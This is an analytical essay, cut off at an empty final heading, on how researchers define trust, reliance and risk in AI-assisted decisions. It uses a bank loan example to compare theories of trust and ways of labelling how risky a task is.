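# Defining risk in decisions made with AI, and when trust is warranted

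## What trust, reliance and risk mean

In an AI-assisted decision, an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives a person a recommendation or prediction, and the person makes the final choice. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) lists mortgage approval, hiring, college admissions and prison sentencing among the areas where such advice had come into use. Researchers who study these decisions mostly want to know whether the person trusts the system and whether she should. Many hold that trust can exist only where the trusting person faces some risk (the risk condition). They use "risk" to mean quite different things, and lawmakers may mean something else.

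Suppose an applicant asks a bank for a $10,000 loan. An AI system estimates an 8 percent probability that he will default, meaning fail to repay, and recommends approval. The loan officer reads this alongside the application and approves or refuses the loan. She is the decision-maker, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Real lending works roughly like this, according to *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a software toolkit for explaining the output of AI models. A loan officer typically makes the final decision, and she wants to know why the model recommends approval or refusal and how well similar customers have repaid their loans.

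A loan officer and an applicant can both lose, though in different ways. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2020) use credit scoring as an example. The officer risks approving an applicant who defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan he deserves or charged a higher rate for it. Jacovi et al. add that the question of trust arises for the applicant only if he has some choice about whether the AI system is used on him, and applicants often have none.

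### Trust and reliance

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) points out that the definition of trust AI researchers use most comes from older work on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which discusses autopilots, ship navigation and paper mills, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. The loan officer's goal is to lend to people who will repay. She is uncertain because nobody yet knows whether this applicant will. She is vulnerable if the system's failure would expose her to a loss, such as a bad loan that counts against her at her next review.

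Lee and See built on the work of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* defines trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. This willingness is closer to an intention, whereas Lee and See define trust as an attitude. They explain the difference using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the officer believes that the system has been right about similar applicants, comes to regard its advice favourably, intends to follow it, and then approves the loan. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude because many other factors, such as workload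 and self-confidence, can intervene between attitude and behaviour.

The definitions differ little for most purposes, since both include vulnerability, but the difference matters for prediction systems. Mayer and colleagues discuss a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain. They argue that he takes a risk but does not trust the weather. The meteorologists who advise him do not control the weather, so his opinion of their accuracy only affects how large he thinks the risk is. A system that predicts default is much like the meteorologists, because it does not control whether the applicant repays. On a strict reading of Mayer and colleagues, the officer may only be taking a risk on the applicant with the help of a forecast. Lee and See's definition fits her situation more easily, because it only requires that the system help her reach her goal.

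Reliance is the observable act of following or using the AI's advice, and either trust or reliance can occur without the other. An officer may trust the system and still ignore it because she has no time to consult it or because consulting it takes more effort than it saves. She may also follow it without trusting it because the bank disciplines staff who override the score. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. A bank that finds its officers agreeing with the AI in 95 of 100 cases therefore learns little about their trust, and it learns little about their reliance either unless it knows what they would have decided alone.

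Experimenters deal with that last difficulty by recording the decision twice. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), American crowd workers read a loan application and rated how likely they were to approve it on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's predicted probability of repayment and could change their rating. Afterwards they learned whether the borrower had repaid, and rated their trust in the system on a seven-point scale. Different participants saw different versions of the predictions, one of which corrected for people's known tendency to treat small probabilities as larger, and large ones as smaller, than they are.

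Participants' decisions followed the corrected predictions significantly more closely than any other version, but their trust ratings showed no apparent difference. Nizri and colleagues suggest that behaviour may reveal a trust that people find hard to put into words. That is possible, but if trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, the simpler reading is that the correction changed reliance and left trust about the same. The trust ratings also came from single questions, which Scharowski and colleagues warn are a poor way to measure complex psychological states, so the study could have missed a real difference in trust.

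### Trustworthiness

The officer's trust in the system is separate from the system's trustworthiness, which is its actual capacity to do what she trusts it to do. Scharowski and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which is her estimate of that capacity. An officer who has watched the system get twenty loans right in a row will probably rate it highly, but her estimate may be too high if all twenty applicants had steady salaries and the next one is self-employed.

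The example also shows why "is it trustworthy?" is an incomplete question. Mayer and colleagues insist on asking what a party is trusted to do, because ability in one area need not carry over to another. Jacovi and Miller apply the same requirement to AI through the idea of a contract, an explicit or implicit commitment about how the system will behave. A credit model could fulfill a contract to be accurate but break one to treat applicants of different races equally. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it and when it would change if that trustworthiness changed.

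Raees and Papangelis call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI's correct advice and rejects its incorrect advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These definitions work well for questions that have a definite answer when they are asked, but less well for the loan. If the officer approves it on a predicted 8 percent chance of default and the applicant defaults, the advice turned out badly, but about eight in every hundred such approvals will end in default even if the system is working perfectly.

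### Five senses of risk

In everyday speech, people use "risk" loosely for situations where something bad may or may not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (Sven Ove Hansson, 2007, revised 2022) distinguishes five more specialized meanings, all of which are useful to a bank.

Risk can mean an unwanted event that may or may not occur, or the cause of such an event, and neither sense involves a number. "The main risk on this loan is default" uses the first sense, as does an applicant who says he runs the risk of refusal. People use the second sense when they call smoking a health risk. A manager who calls irregular income a risk means that it can cause default, and a critic who calls the AI system itself a risk means that a faulty prediction could lead a loan officer to approve a loan she should have refused.

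Risk can also mean the probability of an unwanted event, which makes it a number. In this sense, the risk on the $10,000 loan is 8 percent. The number depends on which event is meant. Suppose the system predicts a 40 percent chance that a second applicant will default, and recommends refusing him. The lender sees a 40 percent risk in approving the loan. The applicant can point out that the same prediction implies a 60 percent chance that the bank is turning away someone who would have repaid.

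In technical work, risk usually means the statistical expectation value, which is the probability of an event multiplied by a measure of its severity. Hansson traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power, and reports that some risk analysts now accept no other. If the bank would lose $6,000 on a default after recovering what it can, the risk on the first loan is 0.08 × $6,000, or $480. A larger loan with a 1 percent chance of a $48,000 loss also has a risk of $480. The two loans are therefore equally risky in this sense, although the larger one has only an eighth of the risk if risk means probability.

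Decision theorists use "risk" in a fifth sense, which is almost the opposite of the ordinary one. They say that a person decides "under risk" when she knows the relevant probabilities, and "under uncertainty" when she does not, or knows them only in part. An officer who has no idea how likely default is would therefore face uncertainty and no risk, although most people would think her position the more dangerous one. With the AI's figure of 8 percent, she appears to move from uncertainty to risk. But Hansson argues that, strictly, only idealized cases such as fair dice and coins have known probabilities, and that treating a real decision as one under risk simplifies it. The simplification is safer in some cases than in others. He contrasts the failure rate of a component that engineers have used for years with an expert's guess about a new one.

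A prediction of loan default can fall at either end of that contrast. Developers can check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that about 8 percent of the borrowers it gives an 8 percent chance of default do default. On the loan data of Nizri and colleagues, a standard correction cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from about 6 percentage points to about 0.6. The officer can reasonably treat the probability as known for applicants who resemble those in such data, but an 8 percent prediction for a kind of borrower the bank has never lent to is closer to the expert's guess.

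Objective risk can differ from subjective, or perceived, risk. In Hansson's example, a hiker who does not know that the grass snake has no venom is uncertain whether it can poison her, but she is at no risk of poisoning. Conversely, a loan officer who feels sure that an applicant will repay perceives no risk, whatever the default rate among similar applicants. Perceived risk is a person's own judgment of how likely and how bad a loss is. Hansson notes that people's sense of control over a danger, as well as their estimate of the odds, affects how serious they think it is.

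### One loan, several answers

These different senses cause problems when people don't say which one they mean, and researchers studying AI advice often don't. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants judged loan applications from eleven features, such as the loan amount and the applicant's income, and could revise their judgment after seeing an AI's advice. The experimenters chose loan approval as a critical decision with "a clear risk" in adopting that advice. Adopting it is risky in real lending, but whether it is risky for someone judging a simulated application depends on what, if anything, the participant loses by being wrong.

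Ashoori and Weisz checked that their participants saw the stakes (the size of what can be lost or gained) as intended. They asked how stressful a bad outcome would be for the affected person, and the average rating was 3.7 out of 7 for a meal plan and 6.3 for a prison sentence. The affected person was the diner or the defendant, not the participant whose trust the study measured.

Several people can judge the risk of the $10,000 loan differently without any of them being mistaken about the loan. A researcher calls it risky because it is a credit decision, and credit decisions can do serious harm. A legislature that lists credit scoring as a high-risk use would class it as high-risk, as it would a $300 loan. The bank's analyst calculates an expected loss of $480, compares it with the interest the bank expects to earn, and calls the risk small. The officer may sincerely say that she is risking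 nothing, if her pay and standing do not depend on how the loan turns out. If trust needs risk, these people will disagree about whether the officer's attitude to the AI system can count as trust, and no further fact about the applicant or the model will settle the disagreement.

Risk has three competing definitions. Some researchers and lawmakers treat it as a property of the kind of decision, so that approving a mortgage is risky and choosing a song is not, no matter who is choosing. Others define it as expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Still others define it in relation to the person who relies on the AI, based on what she perceives and what she could personally lose.

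## Why trust is said to require risk

The claim that trust requires risk comes from research on why people trust each other. In *Trust and suspicion*, the psychologist Morton Deutsch (1958) held that a person trusts that something will happen if she expects it, acts on that expectation, and sees that she would lose more by being wrong than she would gain by being right. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter meet this definition, because they gain an evening out if things go as they expect, but their child may come to harm if they are wrong.

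Deutsch studied trust in the laboratory with the Prisoner's Dilemma, according to FORRT's *Trust*, a reference entry from a network for open research training. Two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst result. A player who cooperates because she expects her partner to do the same therefore risks a loss. But cooperation alone doesn't establish trust, because later work cited by Mayer and colleagues found that players in such games can appear to trust each other when they are acting from other motives.

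### Trust and confidence

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann used risk to separate trust from confidence. His chapter *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, first published in 1988 (Luhmann, 2000), describes confidence as the normal case. People go for a Sunday walk without seriously considering that a car might leave the road and hit them, because the possibility is remote and they wouldn't know how to live if they took every such possibility seriously. Trust applies when a person chooses to take a risk they could avoid. Someone who buys a used car knows that it may turn out to be a bad one, and could avoid that risk by going without the car.

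The two attitudes also lead people to react differently when their expectations fail. The walker blames the driver, but the buyer has to consider his own part in the failure, because he chose the car. Luhmann therefore calls a possible harm, whatever its probability, a risk if it depends on the person's own decision and a danger if it does not.

Two loan officers might both approve every loan that an AI system recommends. One is confident in the system because it has never occurred to her that it could be wrong. The other knows that it could be wrong and could review the file herself, but she follows the recommendation anyway, so she trusts it. Their decision logs would look the same. An applicant who cannot refuse to have the system score him is in danger of being wrongly refused a loan but, in Luhmann's terms, takes no risk. He can at most be confident in the system, which fits Jacovi and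 Miller's proviso about applicants without a choice.

Confidence can turn into trust without any change in the trusted party. Luhmann thinks this happens when people realize they could avoid the relationship. If the bank lets its officers switch the system off, an officer who leaves it on has made a choice she may regret.

Seligman (2001) distinguishes confidence from trust differently than Luhmann does. In *Trust and the Changing Terms of Social Solidarity*, people have confidence when they know what to expect, and need trust when they don't. An officer who has studied a year of the system's errors might have confidence in Seligman's sense, because she knows roughly how often it fails, but trust in Luhmann's sense, because she still decides whether to follow it.

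Luhmann also repeats Deutsch's requirement that the possible damage exceed the advantage, arguing that the choice would otherwise be a matter of rational calculation. But a choice can meet this requirement and still be one that calculation supports. Suppose the $10,000 loan would earn the bank $900 in interest if the applicant repays, and cost it $6,000 if he defaults. The possible damage is much greater than the advantage, so the loan meets Deutsch's requirement. Yet with an 8 percent chance of default, the bank would still gain $348 on average, so calculation also favours approval. Luhmann's other test, whether a bad outcome would make the person regret what she did, doesn't depend on opposing trust to calculation.

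### From colleagues to AI systems

By the 1990s, researchers mostly agreed that risk mattered to trust, but Mayer and colleagues wrote that nobody had settled whether risk comes before trust, is the same thing as trust, or results from it. Like Deutsch, they held that people need trust only in risky situations, and they used this to separate trust from cooperation. In their example, an employee cooperates with a colleague she doesn't trust, because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her interests. She appears to trust him, but she sees little risk in cooperating. A loan officer may be in a similar position if the bank never holds her responsible for a loan that an AI system recommended.

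In *Not So Different After All*, Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998) compared research on trust across several disciplines and found two shared conditions for trust, perceived risk and interdependence, which means that one party cannot get what it wants without relying on another. They define trust as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because she has positive expectations of someone else's intentions or behaviour. They add that trust is not itself a behaviour or a choice, such as the choice to take a risk, although it can lead to either. Trust therefore requires that a risk exist, but not that the person has already taken it.

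Jacovi and Miller stated this condition most explicitly for AI. They define risk as an event that is undesirable for the trusting person, results from her interaction with the AI, and is possible but not certain. They argue, roughly, that people trust in order to anticipate how another party will behave when something could go wrong, and that trusting involves accepting vulnerability to what that party does. To accept a vulnerability, a person has to perceive it, so she must see the event as both undesirable and possible. Otherwise she has accepted no vulnerability, and the question of trust doesn't arise.

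For the loan officer, the event is a default that follows from a bad score. If she doesn't care whether applicants default, or believes the system can never be wrong, she doesn't trust it in this sense, however often she follows it. Oddly, this means that a system that really could never be wrong would leave her nothing to trust it about. Distrust also requires risk. Jacovi and Miller understand it as refusing to be vulnerable because the other party may not act in one's interest. An officer with nothing to lose doesn't distrust the system if she ignores it, perhaps because she is bored or busy.

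This argument depends mostly on how trust is defined. If trusting a system meant only believing that it is accurate, an officer could trust it with nothing at stake, and no fact about her would show otherwise. The reason to prefer the narrower definition, which requires risk, is that it distinguishes attitudes that may differ in practice. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) also holds that a person who recognises no risk has confidence and not trust, and it warns that experimenters can easily mistake confidence or cooperation for trust if they don't define trust. An officer who agrees with the system because nothing depends on it might stop agreeing once something does. Whether people actually behave this way has to be tested and doesn't follow from the definition.

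### Trivial tasks

If trust requires risk, some experiments meant to measure trust do not measure it. Suppose a participant reads a one-line film review, sees at once that it is positive, learns that an AI system agrees, and rates how much she trusts the system. She was already sure of the answer, so nothing the system did could have harmed her. Jacovi and Miller conclude that such experiments measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

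They illustrate the point with ERASER, a collection of language datasets that researchers use to study whether people can interpret a model's decisions. They rate each dataset on two scales: how much effort the task takes a person, estimated from the length of the text, and how serious the consequences of a mistake could be. They set the effort boundary at around 774 tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes a few minutes to read. The common-sense questions average 28 tokens and exist only to test models, so they fail on both scales. Mistakes in fact-checking could be harmful, but the texts in that dataset average 327 tokens, which is below the effort boundary. Only two or three of the seven datasets pass on both scales. In one of these, the task is to decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment had a significant effect, and the articles average 4,761 tokens.

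The effort scale is included because people depend more on an AI when the work is hard to do themselves. It serves much the same purpose as interdependence does for Rousseau and colleagues, because a person may have a lot to lose and still not need the system. The time a task takes is a crude measure of this dependence, though. A chest X-ray takes only a moment to look at, but someone without medical training would depend on the AI completely. Jacovi and Miller admit that difficulty depends on more than time, and that even easy tasks may call for trust if the stakes are high.

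They also say that vulnerability depends on how someone uses the system. A doctor who misreads an article about a trial because of the AI may harm a patient, but someone who reads the same article in an experiment may have no more to lose than a participant who judges simulated loans.

People can still test an AI without being vulnerable to it. Jacovi and Miller compare an expert who checks a model's reasoning to a teacher, who can grade students without being vulnerable to them. Similarly, a bank's analysts can establish that a credit model is accurate without trusting it.

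### Trust first, then risk

Mayer and colleagues seem to contradict this when they write that "one does not need to risk anything in order to trust." In their model, trust forms first, from a person's general readiness to trust others and her view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. She then compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation. If her trust is greater, she takes the risk, and otherwise she doesn't. For example, a supervisor who trusts an employee may be willing to let her handle an important account, but he takes the risk only when he lets her do it.

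In this model, perceived risk covers everything that makes the decision dangerous, such as how much the account is worth, except the supervisor's opinion of the employee. Including his doubts about the employee would count them twice, as low trust and as high risk.

Suppose a loan officer approves the $10,000 loan on the AI's recommendation, but later that day checks a $400,000 mortgage herself. A researcher who measures trust by how often she follows the system would conclude that her trust had fallen. In Mayer and colleagues' model, her trust may have stayed the same while the perceived risk rose above it. They give no units for comparing the two, so the model can predict that she will become more cautious as risk rises, but not the loan size at which she will start checking for herself.

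A newer human-factors model also uses this comparison. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) uses "perceived trustworthiness" for the attitude that Lee and See call trust, and keeps "trust" for the intention to use the AI. A person forms that intention by weighing perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk. In the paper's example, a driver is on the interstate in ordinary traffic when an outdated navigation system suggests local roads. She'll probably arrive slightly early if she stays on the interstate, but may arrive early or late if she follows the system.

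She should ignore the advice if she wants to be on time. But she may follow it even if she knows exactly how good the navigation system is, because she has little confidence in her own judgment and thinks the interstate is worse than it is. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can't judge whether trust is appropriate just by comparing perceived with actual trustworthiness. They also need to know what would happen without the AI.

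This is a useful addition, but it changes the meaning of "perceived risk." In Mayer's model, it is the risk of the trusting act, so more of it makes a person less likely to rely on the other party. In the driver's case, it is the risk she expects if she doesn't use the AI, so more of it makes her more likely to rely on the AI. Wisniewski and colleagues present their model as a reading of Mayer's, but the two can predict opposite results. Telling drivers that the interstate is blocked raises perceived risk in the newer model, and they should follow the navigation system more. Telling them that the local roads flood raises the risk of following the system, which is perceived risk in Mayer's sense, and they should follow it less.

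The disagreement with Jacovi and Miller is smaller than the quoted sentence suggests. Mayer and colleagues also hold that people need trust only in risky situations, and that being vulnerable means having something important to lose. Wisniewski and colleagues say in a footnote that trust isn't a relevant attitude when the AI is certain to help. They all connect trust with risk, but they differ over whether a person can trust before she faces the risk. For Mayer and colleagues, trust is like being willing to lend a friend money, which someone can be for years even if the friend never asks. Jacovi and Miller treat trust as part of a particular interaction, in which the person accepts a vulnerability that she can see.

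This difference affects what a trust rating can mean when a participant has nothing to lose. On Mayer's view, the rating might still capture a real willingness, though it may not predict what she would do with something at stake. On Jacovi and Miller's view, it doesn't measure trust, even if it predicts her behavior. Mayer's view seems more useful here because researchers can test it by collecting ratings without stakes, adding stakes, and seeing whether the people who gave high ratings are the ones who keep relying on the system. If they aren't, Jacovi and Miller's view gains a good deal of support.

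Some research on people suggests that trust matters mainly when there is something to lose. Balliet and Van Lange pooled many studies of trust and cooperation and argue that the results support limiting the concept of trust to situations of conflict, where what is good for one person may be bad for another. It is unclear how far this applies to an AI system, which doesn't gain anything when the loan officer loses, although the company that sells it might.

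The sociologists Frederiksen and Heinskou (2015) call the theoretical link between trust and risk fallacious and trace part of the problem to Luhmann. They argue that theories that link the two treat trust as a bet on a specific outcome, whereas trust is directed at an ongoing process. In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, an interview study of trust between people, Frederiksen found that trust and risk are better understood as different ways of dealing with uncertainty than as parts of one decision. Interviewees worked to contain risk so that they could go on trusting.

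If this is right, an officer who looks up the system's error rate before every approval is managing a risk and has to some extent stopped trusting the system. This is a serious problem for models in which people weigh trust against perceived risk. It is less serious for the risk condition, because a person can know they are exposed to a loss without calculating anything. Frederiksen's interviews were also about trust between people, who have a shared history that an officer and a credit model may lack.

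### How much risk is enough

Jacovi and Miller set no minimum size for the loss. The person only has to regard the event as undesirable and possible. Yet *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments with people who receive AI advice, reports that they argue researchers can manipulate and evaluate trust only in high-stakes scenarios. The survey treats tasks in law, medicine, education and finance as mostly high-stakes, and leisure and invented tasks as mostly low-stakes.

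Even a small loss satisfies Jacovi and Miller's definition. The survey's account of it changes the question from whether there is any loss to how large the loss is, and makes that easy to answer by looking at the subject of the task instead of the person doing it. This reading is understandable, because Jacovi and Miller plot datasets by how serious the undesirable event would be, and recommend studying trust only where people face vulnerability and considerable effort. But that is advice about choosing good test cases.

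These changes affect which experiments can study trust. A participant might use an AI to help her guess which songs became hits, gaining 10 cents for a right answer and losing 20 cents for a wrong one. If she minds losing 20 cents, she meets Jacovi and Miller's condition, and even Deutsch's requirement that the loss be greater than the gain. But her task is low-stakes, so on the survey's version it can't be used to study trust. Another participant might receive a flat fee for guessing whether a fictional defendant will reoffend. Criminal justice is a high-stakes domain, but if she loses nothing by guessing wrong, she takes no risk, so there is no trust.

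Older definitions of trust give some support to a minimum stake, which might seem to rule out 20 cents. Mayer and colleagues write that something of importance must be at stake, and cite an earlier demand for "meaningful incentives". But "meaningful" is a much weaker requirement than "high-stakes". A driver who follows her navigation system to work risks only arriving late, and it would be strange to say that she can't trust it for that reason.

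Lai and colleagues are more careful elsewhere, writing that a low-stakes task "may not create an ideal condition" for studying trust. This is a sensible warning, and it doesn't make high stakes a requirement. They also worry about the field's heavy focus on high-stakes domains when the participants and consequences in a study don't resemble the real ones. A researcher who considers only whether the domain is high-stakes could wrongly believe that hiring people online to judge cases from a bail dataset satisfies the risk condition.

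### Whether trust is the right question

An older objection is that nobody can trust a tool, so the risk condition doesn't belong in AI research. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance on objects, such as a stool. Someone sitting on a stool that breaks may be hurt but hardly betrayed. Jacovi and Miller reply that people can feel betrayed by AI models because they treat these tools as if they had intentions. This reply only works for users who do treat them that way. A person who talks to a chatbot every day may well do so, but an officer who reads "8 percent" on a screen may think of the system much as she thinks of a thermometer. By Jacovi and Miller's account, her attitude would then be reliance. Under Lee and See's broader definition, which allows trust in machines without attributing intentions to them, the risk condition still applies to her.

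More recently, Benk and Sokol (2026) accept that people can trust AI but argue that researchers care too much about it. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, they criticise the widespread aim of trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust to the system's trustworthiness. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. But the path has no trees to shelter her, and when the storm gets worse she slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

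The hiker's trust was well calibrated, but we can infer very little from that about whether she decided well. Benk and Sokol argue that she could have dealt with her uncertainty in other ways, such as waiting for the fog to clear, turning back, or asking someone with more experience. Following the AI is a form of delegation, which is one of several strategies. Researchers who ask only whether she should trust the AI have assumed that the decision is between two paths and that the shorter one is better.

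Benk and Sokol connect this to the difference between small-world and large-world decisions. In a small world, the possible outcomes are known, even if some of their probabilities are not. In a large world, people may not know all the outcomes or even what they want, and the AI's advice may change what they want. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to judge the system against, and a large-world decision may not have one. Benk and Sokol think experimenters often avoid this problem by turning large-world decisions into small-world ones, which makes trust measurable but leaves out most of what made the decision hard.

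Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration needs more than better mathematics. Other researchers have measured reliance with statistical decision theory, comparing what people do with what an ideal decision-maker would do. Benk and Sokol answer that this method requires a known value for every outcome, and that finding those values is the difficult part. Their answer seems right for the hiker but less so for many loans, where the applicant either repays or defaults and the bank knows fairly well how much it would gain or lose in each case.

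The better reply is that their objection applies to calibration, and the risk condition can hold without calibration. They use "risk" in the decision theorists' sense, which requires known probabilities. If trust required them too, the hiker couldn't trust anything in the fog, where she might need to. For Jacovi and Miller, she faces a risk as long as she sees that following the tool could lead to something bad. She doesn't have to list every outcome or know which path is best.

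Their idea of a contract also helps explain what went wrong. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but the hiker needed shelter. If she trusted it to find the shorter path, her trust was warranted, and her mistake was asking for the wrong thing. Her trust was unwarranted if she expected the tool to get her home safely, since nothing suggests it could do that. Either way, asking what she trusted it to do reveals the mismatch that Benk and Sokol say a narrow focus on trust conceals. They argue that researchers apply calibration to problems it doesn't fit, not that trust is irrelevant. The hiker is a good example, because knowing how far to trust the tool about distance wouldn't have led her to ask about the trees.

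## Risk as a property of the kind of decision

Researchers who treat risk as a property of the kind of decision usually label it either by the decision's domain, such as medicine or leisure, or by the worst thing that could happen if the decision goes wrong.

Either kind of label has practical advantages. A researcher can label a task before she recruits anyone, and a bank can decide which AI systems need close supervision before the first customer applies. Neither has to know how often the system makes mistakes, which nobody knows for a new system. Lawmakers likewise list high-risk uses of AI before they know who will use the systems.

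The label also stays the same when the user's opinion changes. Suppose a loan officer becomes so confident in an AI system that she stops seeing risk in following it. If risk depended on her perception, her loans would count as less risky as she became less careful, even though a wrong prediction would harm applicants at least as much as before. A bank that classes all lending as high-risk will keep checking her decisions no matter how confident she is.

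Labels could also help researchers compare experiments. Lai and colleagues ask whether findings about medical diagnosis also hold for bail decisions, and how to interpret different results from a diagnosis task and a film recommendation task. They propose that researchers state each task's risk, the expertise it requires, how subjective the answer is, and whether the AI imitates human judgment or finds patterns that people may miss. A reader who knows that an experiment used a low-risk task would be careful about applying its findings on reliance to high-risk tasks.

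### Labels by domain

Lai and colleagues sort the tasks in their survey into eight domains and a group for the rest. The mostly high-stakes domains are law, medicine, finance and education, with tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, diagnosing COVID-19, approving loans and forecasting which students will drop out. Leisure tasks, such as recommending music, are mostly low-stakes. Professional tasks vary, because decisions about staff are high-stakes but sorting emails by topic is not.

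The risk of a generic task, such as recognising objects in photographs, is unclear because it depends on the application. Software that spots people in images might sort someone's holiday photos or help steer a car.

They also list "artificial" as a level of risk alongside high and low. This level seems to suit invented tasks, such as choosing medicines for aliens, where no real patient can be harmed. But they describe these tasks as mostly low-stakes, so it is unclear what the extra level adds.

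Lai and colleagues point out the main weakness of domain labels. Medicine includes both diagnosing cancer and annotating medical notes, so knowing that an experiment used a medical task doesn't help much in judging whether its results will generalize. Finance and business is just as mixed, since it includes both freezing a bank account on suspicion of money laundering, which could leave an innocent customer unable to pay rent, and guessing which marketing email customers will prefer.

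Researchers also disagree about the labels. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 127 papers on decisions made with AI and found that 67.7 percent of the studies did not state how risky their task was. After labelling those tasks themselves, the reviewers counted 54.8 percent of all studies as low-stakes and 39.7 percent as high-stakes, while the rest used both kinds of task. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that most studies focus on high-stakes domains.

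The two reviews cover different years and journals, which may explain part of the gap. But they also classify some tasks differently. Salimzadeh and colleagues list predicting house prices as low-stakes, whereas Lai and colleagues put it under finance and business, where they consider most tasks high-stakes. Either label could be right, depending on how the valuation is used. A homeowner may look up an estimate out of curiosity, while a bank may use one to decide whether to lend $400,000. If reviewers label the same task differently, their labels can't make experiments comparable.

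Even when researchers agree on which tasks are high-risk, those tasks tend to differ from low-risk ones in other ways. Lai and colleagues note that high-risk tasks usually require expertise and low-risk ones usually don't. Salimzadeh and colleagues found that more than 93 percent of the least complex tasks in their review were low-stakes and required no specialist knowledge. If people rely on AI more when diagnosing a disease than when choosing a film, they may be responding to the task's difficulty rather than its risk.

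### Harm and reversibility

Judging each task by its consequences avoids some of these problems, but the worst imaginable consequence is too strict a test. A driver could die in a crash on the route her navigation system suggests, yet few people would call route planning a high-risk decision. Whoever assigns the label has to decide which consequences are likely enough to count, so the label depends on a judgment about probability, even if an unstated one.

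*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes three levels of risk. In low-risk tasks, bad outcomes are minimal and easy to reverse. Intermediate-risk tasks have moderate consequences and often involve sensitive information, while high-risk tasks have serious implications for human safety or involve sensitive information. In this framework, the AI's role depends on both the risk and the complexity of the task. The AI can work alone on simple, low-risk tasks, but people should closely supervise it when it dispenses medication, which is simple but high-risk. In complex, high-risk decisions, a person should lead and the AI should challenge their reasoning.

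Reversibility helps explain why similar mistakes can call for different amounts of care. A user can recover an email that a filter wrongly marked as spam, but she can't take back one she sent to the wrong person. Reversibility is less useful as a fixed property of a kind of decision. A bank can reconsider a loan it refused, but this won't help an applicant if someone else has since bought the house he needed the money for. The bank may also never learn of its mistake, because an applicant it refuses has no chance to show that he would have repaid.

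The boundaries between the levels are also unclear. Sensitive information appears in both the intermediate and the high level, so a task that involves medical records but little danger could belong to either. Afroogh and colleagues support their treatment of intermediate risk with a study by Dai and Singh, who found that doctors should sometimes avoid AI for intermediate-risk patients. But that study compared patients with different levels of risk, not different kinds of task. It suggests that the best use of AI can vary within one kind of medical decision, so a single label for the task may not be enough. Afroogh and colleagues themselves recommend AI assistance, with safeguards, for basic financial transactions, which they class as intermediate-risk.

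A researcher can avoid such generalizations by labelling individual cases. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. An AI model assessed how irreversible the outcome of each task was, who outside the conversation it affected, and how serious a mistake would be. It then assigned the task to one of four levels of stakes. The lowest level includes personal notes, and the highest includes contracts with legal liability. About a third of the conversations involved no task with clear stakes, and 12 percent of the rest were high-stakes.

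Their results show that a conversation's domain can be a poor guide to its stakes. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average level, but only about 24 percent of its conversations were high-stakes. Personal health and lifestyle guidance averaged 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly below creative content at 1.25.

The low score for health probably reflects the criteria more than the danger. The instructions defined high-stakes tasks as those that are irreversible or have major public, financial or legal impact. Deciding whether chest pain can wait until Monday is private and produces nothing for other people to see, so the model might well give a question about it a low rating. Afroogh and colleagues would presumably call the question high-risk because it concerns the person's safety. The small difference between health and creative content may also be unreliable. For each characteristic,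 Shao and colleagues revised their instructions until the model's ratings matched their own on ten sample conversations from another dataset, but privacy protections kept them from checking its ratings of the Claude conversations.

Labelling individual cases also loses much of the appeal of labels, because a bank wants to know in advance which decisions need supervision, and the model could rate a conversation only after it had taken place. More detailed kinds, such as "small consumer loan" and "large mortgage", would be a reasonable compromise, but the more detailed they are, the more whoever applies the labels has to know about the person and the circumstances.

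Salimzadeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants checked requests to run software on company computers. The task was the same in both versions, but the story around it differed. In the high-stakes version, a malicious hacker was targeting the participants, and in the low-stakes version, they would be invited to a party if they did well. Someone who defends labels by kind could fairly reply that stopping a hacker is a different kind of decision from checking routine requests, but then neither the domain nor the task is enough to determine the label.

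### The car and the chatbot

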